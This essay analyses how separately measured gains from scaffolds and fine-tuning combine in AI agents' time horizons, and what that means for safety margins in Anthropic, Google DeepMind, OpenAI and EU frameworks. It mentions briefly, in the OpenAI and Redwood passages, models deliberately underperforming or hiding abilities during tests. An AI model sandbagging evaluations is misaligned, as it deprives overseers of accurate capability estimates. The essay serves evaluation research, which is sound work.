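| Baseline | 0.40 | 1.7 hours | 1 |
| Better planner | 0.20 | 3.5 hours | 2 |
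| Better tool interface | 0.32 | 2.2 hours | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.12 | 5.8 hours | 3.33 |

The product of the separate gains is 2.5, but the two changes together give a gain of 3.33. The tool interface removes 0.08 failures per hour from either agent, which is a fifth of the original agent's failures but two-fifths of the failures that remain with the better planner. The combined gain exceeds the product for any two fixes that address different causes of failure. If the fixes remove x and y from a total failure rate r, the combined gain is r/(r − x − y), and the product of the separate gains is r²/((r − x)(r − y)). The combined gain is larger because (r − x)(r − y) exceeds r(r − x − y) by xy.

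The gains are additive in the failure rate, which is proportional to 1/h, but not in log-odds. On tasks as long as the original horizon, the planner alone adds 153 Elo points and the tool interface alone adds 52, but together they add 254, more than the sum of 205.

By contrast, two fixes for the same cause multiply the horizon by less than the product of their separate gains. Suppose the better planner and a fine-tuned model each remove two-thirds of planning mistakes, so each alone doubles the horizon. If they prevent the same mistakes, using both still only doubles it. If they work independently, the planning error rate falls to 0.033 and the total to 0.133, which triples the horizon rather than quadrupling it. Even removing every planning mistake would only quadruple this agent's horizon, because tool errors would remain.

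Scaffolds can also introduce new failures. Suppose a scaffold cuts planning mistakes by two-thirds but adds 0.05 formatting errors per hour, and multiplies the baseline agent's horizon by 1.6. For a stronger agent that makes 0.03 planning mistakes and 0.1 tool errors per hour, the same scaffold would raise the total error rate from 0.13 to 0.16 per hour and shorten the horizon by almost a fifth. Under this model, a crossover can occur just because the stronger agent already makes few of the mistakes the scaffold prevents.

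### Whether the rate is constant

Ord found that the constant-rate model fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues well, although it uses one number per agent and METR's curve uses two. The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that would be 52 minutes. METR's estimate is about 30 minutes, but its interval runs from 9 to 80 minutes, so this result alone can't show whether the prediction is right. For Opus 4.6, the prediction is nearly four hours, but METR's fitted value is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR's correction for noisy task lengths narrows the gap but doesn't close it, giving a prediction of about 2 hours 30 minutes and a fitted value of about 1 hour 16 minutes.

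Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that agents probably become less likely to fail per minute as a task continues. They do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The evidence is a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton (not the Hamilton who studied Elo schedules), who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

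P = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls with time when κ is below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, with no relation between κ and model size. When κ is 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to METR's usual ratio.

The interaction remains after this change. If both causes of failure decline with κ = 0.7, the planner alone multiplies the horizon by 2.7 and the tool interface alone multiplies it by 1.4. The product of these gains is about 3.7, but using both together multiplies the horizon by 5.6. The combined gain exceeds the product because the causes are separate, whatever the shape of the curve.

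The failure rate can also fall without any agent becoming more reliable. If some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length, attempts at the hard ones fail early, and the attempts still running are mostly at easy ones. METR's data contain plenty of this variation. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%.

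This matters for combinations because a fix helps only on tasks that have the fault. Suppose an agent can make only planning mistakes on half of the tasks and only tool errors on the other half, at the same rates as before. The planner and the tool interface then each multiply the horizon by 1.8. If these gains multiplied, the combined gain would be a factor of about 3.3. Together they multiply the horizon by 3.7, which is still more than the product, but by about 13% rather than 33%.

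We can't tell from METR's data which of these curves is right, because the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own logistic curve on held-out tasks. But the curves imply different rules for combining gains, so a good fit to separate agents isn't enough to justify multiplying the gains. Transcripts would be more informative, because an evaluator could use them to sort failed runs by cause before and after each improvement. The failure rates would then give a forecast for the combination, which the evaluator could test by measuring the agent with both improvements.

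### Beyond the longest tasks

Current models have made such tests harder, because an agent that solves nearly every task has no measurable horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. METR replied in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* that the model's true horizon is beyond what the tasks can measure accurately, but that the differences between models are generally significant. METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. METR issued its warning about figures above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

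Any estimate of how far today's models exceed that limit is an extrapolation. Newsroom America describes the original trend as a doubling every four months. If the best model was at 16 hours in May 2026 and the trend continued, the best model in December would be at about 54 hours, more than three times the reliable limit. The true figure could be well above or below that.

AISI had the same problem with cyber tasks. Its suite had six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that without the limit, success rates are so high that horizons cannot be calculated. An evaluator who added a better scaffold to a model with such high success rates would find no gain, and might wrongly conclude that the model could already do everything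 the scaffold helps with.

Even with the tasks METR added in November, its staff describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tests concern judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees considered none of the designs useful. A scaffold that doubles the horizon on automatically scored tasks may not help at all on tests like these. METR had already found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Even a reliable multiple therefore applies to one kind of work, and a capability threshold stated as a horizon needs to specify which kind.

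Keeping AISI's token limit makes time horizons measurable again, but it also keeps the system from performing at its best. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so an improvement may multiply the horizon by less under the limit than it would without one. An evaluator can check this by measuring the gain at two or three token limits, all low enough that the system still fails some tasks, and seeing whether the multiple grows as the limit rises.

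## What this means for capability thresholds in safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Because people will keep improving a new model after it is tested, evaluators leave a safety margin, which is the distance by which the model's measured capability is below the threshold. METR describes the margin as an allowance for dangerous capabilities that later improvements could unlock. The developer might make those improvements before the next round of tests, or outsiders might make them after stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

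For a time horizon, a sufficient margin means that:

measured horizon × combined gain from later improvements < threshold

Evaluators rarely know the combined gain from several improvements. They usually have a separate estimate for each, such as a better scaffold or more fine-tuning, and have to assume how these combine. A safety margin therefore depends on an assumption about whether the gains add up, even if nobody states it.

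### A 10-hour horizon and a 40-hour threshold

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 10 hours and the threshold is 40. Separate tests suggest that better scaffolding would double the horizon and that fine-tuning would multiply it by 1.5. If the gains multiply, the improved system reaches 30 hours and the model passes. Other ways of combining give different results:

| How the gains combine | Combined gain | Horizon | Result |
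|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adds nothing once the scaffold is present | 2 | 20 hours | passes |
| The gains partly overlap | 2.4 | 24 hours | passes |
| The gains multiply | 3 | 30 hours | passes |
| The pair yields a further 1.33 times | 4 | 40 hours | reaches the threshold |
| The pair yields a further 1.5 times | 4.5 | 45 hours | fails |

An interaction factor of 1.33 is enough to raise a 30-hour forecast to the threshold. At the usual slope of METR's curve, that factor equals about 43 Elo points, less than the 54-point standard deviation that Bulut estimated for model-scaffold pair terms on Terminal-Bench. If interactions between scaffolds and fine-tuning were normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation, about one in five pairs with a 30-hour forecast would reach the threshold.

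Developers can also make the opposite error and add safeguards too early. A developer who assumes that the gains multiply will reserve a factor of 3, and so add safeguards once the measured horizon reaches 13.3 hours. If fine-tuning adds nothing to the scaffold, the model wouldn't need safeguards until 20 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the developer would add them more than two months early. A developer who also reserved a factor of 1.5 for a possible interaction would add them at 8.9 hours. The 10-hour model would then need safeguards, although with fine-tuning and the scaffold it would reach only half the threshold.

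Which gains to count depends on who can make them. People who can only use a model through a website can change their prompts and perhaps their scaffold, but they can't fine-tune the model. For them the forecast is 20 hours, and the interaction with fine-tuning doesn't matter. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, so the same model might pass for a restricted release but fail for a release of its weights.

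Errors in the measured horizon, such as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, can matter as much as the interaction between the scaffold and the fine-tuning. Under METR's (2024) example evaluation protocol, the evaluator repeats the tasks until the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise the evaluator treats the model as above the threshold. More runs would make the 10-hour estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how the scaffold and the fine-tuning combine.

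### When developers put numbers on their margins

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 came closest to a numerical rule. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early rules included a 6-fold buffer and using 1% of computation for elicitation. Anthropic also retested after a 4-fold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after three months of improvements made after training.

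The two re-test triggers limited extra training and other improvements separately, but not their combined effect. If the gains multiply, a sixfold buffer and a re-test at a fourfold increase in effective compute leave room for a 1.5-fold gain from everything else. Suppose that three months of fine-tuning and better tools had the same effect as doubling effective compute. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last tested one, improved for slightly less than three months, would not yet have triggered a new test, but its total gain would be almost 7.8-fold, well beyond the buffer. If the improvements overlapped with the extra training, the total might stay below sixfold.

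In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month period to six months. It also dropped the 6-fold buffer and the 1% figure because, it said, the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for anyone to predict the right buffer with confidence. Evaluators would instead try to match the efforts of likely adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

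The old rules had also proved hard to follow. Anthropic's record of policy updates (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6-fold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, but they show that a precise margin can be based on tests that leave out obvious gains.

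The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, set similar intervals. The company aimed to test models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design early-warning tests with an adequate buffer, which also required an assumption about how the two kinds of progress combine.

METR's protocol gives the most detailed procedure. It sorts tasks into levels, each covering a fourfold range of human working time, and adds up the agent's success rates across levels to get a score L, which corresponds to a horizon of 4^L minutes. The evaluator adjusts the score for future scaling and elicitation, then compares the result with the threshold.

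On this scale, 40 hours is one level above 10 hours. Doubling the horizon adds 0.5 to L and multiplying it by 1.5 adds 0.29, so the forecast for both improvements is 0.79, less than one level. The interaction adds 0.29, which brings the total to 1.08, more than one level. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure so that people could state safety buffers in its units, but had not yet tested whether the score met that aim. The protocol left the size of the adjustments to further research and didn't specify whether separate adjustments should add on this scale.

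METR offered one very cautious figure. It considered a catastrophe unlikely if the measured horizon was below one hour, even after a further 4-fold increase in effective compute. Today's leading models have horizons far longer than one hour.

### The frameworks in December 2026

The three developers' current frameworks contain fewer numbers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

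| Framework | Whose efforts it considers | When it calls for a new assessment | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | from people with basic technical training to teams with millions of dollars | every 3–6 months, and for significantly more capable models | no number |
| Google DeepMind | outsiders who may try much harder than its own testers, except in AI research | before a new frontier model's first external release, and for later versions with material gains | a "safety buffer" without a number |
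| OpenAI | the attackers described for each risk | before deployment, and after significant changes to how people can use a model | no number |
| EU Code | realistic attackers and expected users | after material changes in capability, and at least every six months for the most capable models | required, without a number |

None of these frameworks has a rule for combining gains that evaluators have measured separately. The closest is a footnote in Anthropic's policy on what doubling the speed of AI progress means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3-fold in a year, the two are multiplied to give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", and two years' progress in one year would be 81-fold. Multiplying is reasonable there because effective compute is defined as the product of the two. Nothing similar guarantees that the gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning multiply.

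Anthropic no longer prescribes how much elicitation to do. It publishes Risk Reports that describe its tests and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Its thresholds do specify who might misuse a model. For new biological and chemical weapons, this is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. If such a team had the model's weights, it could presumably both fine-tune the model and build a scaffold for it, so the margin would have to cover the gains from both.

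Google DeepMind comes closer to describing a procedure for elicitation. It tries to test models with the scaffolding, run-time computation and other additions that people are likely to use for the threat in question. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main thresholds, to warn that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. If models improve too quickly for this gap to give enough warning, it can test more often or move the alert threshold.

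The framework makes an exception for AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. This partly avoids the problem of combining gains, because the company's researchers already use the model with their best tools and scaffolds. But this approach works only where the developer is likely to be the most skilled user. An attacker, for example, may well be better than the company's testers at getting a model to break into networks.

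Google DeepMind checks new versions of a model after further training to decide whether to repeat its full assessment. If an outsider released a much better scaffold, that would not trigger this check, because the model would not have changed. The company also monitors its models after release, which might reveal the gain from the scaffold, but only once someone is using it.

OpenAI aims to measure a model's full capabilities using the best available scaffolds, and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might achieve. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, evaluators should either overcome this or use a conservative upper bound. Some of OpenAI's thresholds already describe combined systems. One "Critical" cybersecurity threshold describes a tool-equipped model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without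 human help. Testing the model without tools can't show whether it meets this threshold.

The EU Code has the most explicit provisions on safety margins. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment and for the chance that tests missed some of the model's abilities. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Giving the model extra tools or more computation at run time can also call for a new assessment. Each developer decides how wide the margin should be, so two developers could comply while making opposite assumptions about whether gains multiply.

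### Testing the strongest combination

The most direct remedy is to build the improved system and test it. In the worked example, the evaluator would fine-tune the model, run it in the better scaffold and find out whether its horizon is 20, 30 or 45 hours. The evaluator would then not have to assume anything about how those two gains combine, and the margin would have to cover only untested improvements.

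The cost of testing every combination grows quickly with the number of options. Three fine-tuned versions, four scaffolds and three token budgets make 36 systems. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could complete one evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars, and fully evaluating all 36 would cost far more. An evaluator could instead try all 36 on a small set of tasks and fully test only the best few.

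Choosing the best version of each part separately would take fewer tests, but it can miss the strongest combination. SWE-Lego's fine-tuning, for example, helped in some scaffolds and hurt in another. Even a small screening test must therefore include some combinations.

Evaluators can also take a shortcut with faults that someone could easily fix. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures, such as refusals and formatting errors, from real limits on what the model can do. If a spurious failure ruins a run, the evaluator may fix it and start again, correct it by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Letting the agent continue is more informative about combined gains. If half of the runs with a formatting error would have failed later for some other reason, counting them all as successes doubles the apparent benefit of fixing the error.

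Direct tests can't cover improvements that don't exist yet, and their results also depend on how the evaluator elicits the model's abilities. Fine-tuning can help evaluators put an upper bound on the abilities a model is hiding, but not on what new tools or scaffolds could add, as Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned.

### Trying several scaffolds and taking the best

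A developer that can't test every combination can at least try several scaffolds. METR recommends running multiple versions of the agent and using the one with the best results, or explaining why the chosen versions are likely to be the strongest. Each additional scaffold requires roughly one more evaluation, but trying several prevents a model from passing only because the evaluator chose a bad one.

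As with Stockfish patches, picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. Suppose four scaffolds each give the model a true horizon of 10 hours, but each estimate has a standard error of half a doubling. The highest of the four estimates will typically be about 14 hours. This error makes a safety test more cautious, and the evaluator can remove it by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the model's horizon with it on another, as METR's guidelines suggest.

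A more serious weakness is that the search covers only the scaffolds the evaluator has. An attacker could look for one that suits the model, or fine-tune the model to suit the scaffold. The advantage of the best of ten scaffolds, as estimated from Terminal-Bench, would multiply the horizon by about 2.7 at the usual slope, nearly as much as the two improvements in the worked example combined.

### Adding an allowance for interactions

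The cheapest remedy is to multiply the forecast by an extra factor. It needs no new runs, but someone has to choose the factor. An evaluator might use the variation between model-scaffold pairs on public leaderboards and choose an allowance large enough for 95% of them. The answer depends heavily on the leaderboard:

| Source of the allowance | Extra factor | Total reserve with gains of 2 and 1.5 | Safeguards begin at a measured horizon of |
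|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | 13.3 hours |
| Terminal-Bench pairs | 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.4 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified pairs | 2.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 hours |

Both leaderboards mostly measure ordinary programming and command-line work. They show how scaffolds combine with different models, not with fine-tuning, and part of the variation is noise. Neither gives a strong reason to choose 1.8 or 2.7 for dangerous tasks.

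Allowances also become implausibly large when evaluators apply them to every pair of improvements. Five improvements form ten pairs, and a factor of 1.5 for each pair multiplies to about 58. That would be justified only if every interaction were large and in the same direction. But a single factor of 1.5 for all five could easily be too small if two of them depend on each other, as the tools and training in Toolformer do. An allowance is easiest to defend for a specific pair that evaluators have already tested together on similar models.

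### Testing again when the scaffold changes

Testing more often leaves fewer new improvements for the margin to cover. If outside improvements multiply the horizon by 1.5 every three months, a developer that tests every three months needs to allow a factor of 1.5 for them, while one that tests every six months needs to allow 2.25. A developer could also re-test as soon as a major new scaffold appears.

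Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. The results of one round came three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation, and Anthropic extended the interval partly to avoid such rushed work. Testing more often with poor elicitation could increase the gap that the margin has to cover.

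A short screening test would take less work than repeating the full evaluation every time. The evaluator could run the new scaffold on a few dozen well-chosen tasks and repeat the full evaluation only if the result improved by more than a set amount. The evaluator would have to measure that improvement from the last full evaluation. Otherwise a series of small gains, each below the limit, could add up to a large one without triggering another full evaluation.

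Re-testing is least useful once the weights are public or stolen. An evaluator may find that a new scaffold takes the model past the threshold, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards to other people's copies. The original margin therefore has to cover all later improvements, however people combine them.

### Setting thresholds on tasks

A developer can define a threshold as a dangerous task, or a set of tasks, rather than a score, and add safeguards when any tested version of the system completes it. The developer then doesn't have to decide whether gains add in log-odds or multiply the horizon.

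Two invented agents from METR's protocol illustrate why a single score can mislead:

| Length of task for a person | Agent with steady results | Agent with uneven results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon score | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

The steady agent has a horizon nearly three times as long, but only the uneven one completes any of the longest tasks. METR's example of such a task is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of computers under the attacker's control. If the danger comes from tasks like this, a limit on the horizon could stop the steady agent and allow the uneven one.

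Good tasks are difficult to create. METR points out that legal and ethical limits make it hard to simulate real attacks, and that evaluators don't know all the ways an autonomous system could cause harm. Developers can also prepare for a fixed list of tasks, as the earlier evidence on benchmarks showed. If a system fails every dangerous task, evaluators can't tell how close it came to succeeding, which is why METR preferred a continuous score.

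Thresholds on tasks therefore still need a margin. The evaluator could add easier versions of each task, or break each task into stages and record how far the system gets. But an improvement that helps with one stage may be useless until another improvement fixes the next, so the evaluator still needs to test them together.

### How wide should the margin be?

There are good reasons for wide margins. Elicitation has no natural end, since another month of work, another scaffold or a larger token budget might always help. METR's upgrades to GPT-4 gave only a small gain, but it still expected substantial room for improvement. It also noted that developers may have trained less on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, so more easy improvements could remain on the dangerous tasks. People who keep improving a model after release don't have to report what they find.

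An underestimate is also harder to correct than an overestimate. A developer can relax unnecessary safeguards after better tests, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied. This gives the developer a reason to assume a more-than-multiplicative gain when it plans to release a model's weights, even if the evidence for one is weak.

The case against wide margins is that crossing a threshold can have severe consequences for a developer. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Ruling out a capability becomes harder as the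 assumed gains grow, and with a wide enough margin, almost any strong model would fail.

Anthropic has faced the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A numerical allowance for interactions wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because someone would still have to choose the number.

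METR suggested a compromise that works well when it is uncertain how gains interact. It recommended very conservative thresholds for early tests, but argued that the best first response to crossing one is often to pause and run better tests, rather than immediately adopting safeguards against a risk that may not exist. In the worked example, the possible result of 45 hours would be enough to stop the release and test the scaffold and fine-tuning together. The developer could proceed if the combination reached only 20 hours, with a margin of 2 for future improvements, but would need the safeguards if it reached 45.

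This gives the developer a strong incentive to make the second test easy to pass. METR warned about this and called for independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine any new tests. It would also help if the developer committed, before the first test, to the combinations it will run if the forecast comes too close to the threshold.

Developers could also record how well their margins have worked. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their projected capabilities won't significantly underestimate the true ones, and suggests later comparing the projection with what other teams achieve. If evaluators also declared the gain they expected from each improvement and from the combination, each comparison would measure how the improvements interact. After a few generations of models, developers could base their margins on results from dangerous tasks instead of programming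 leaderboards.
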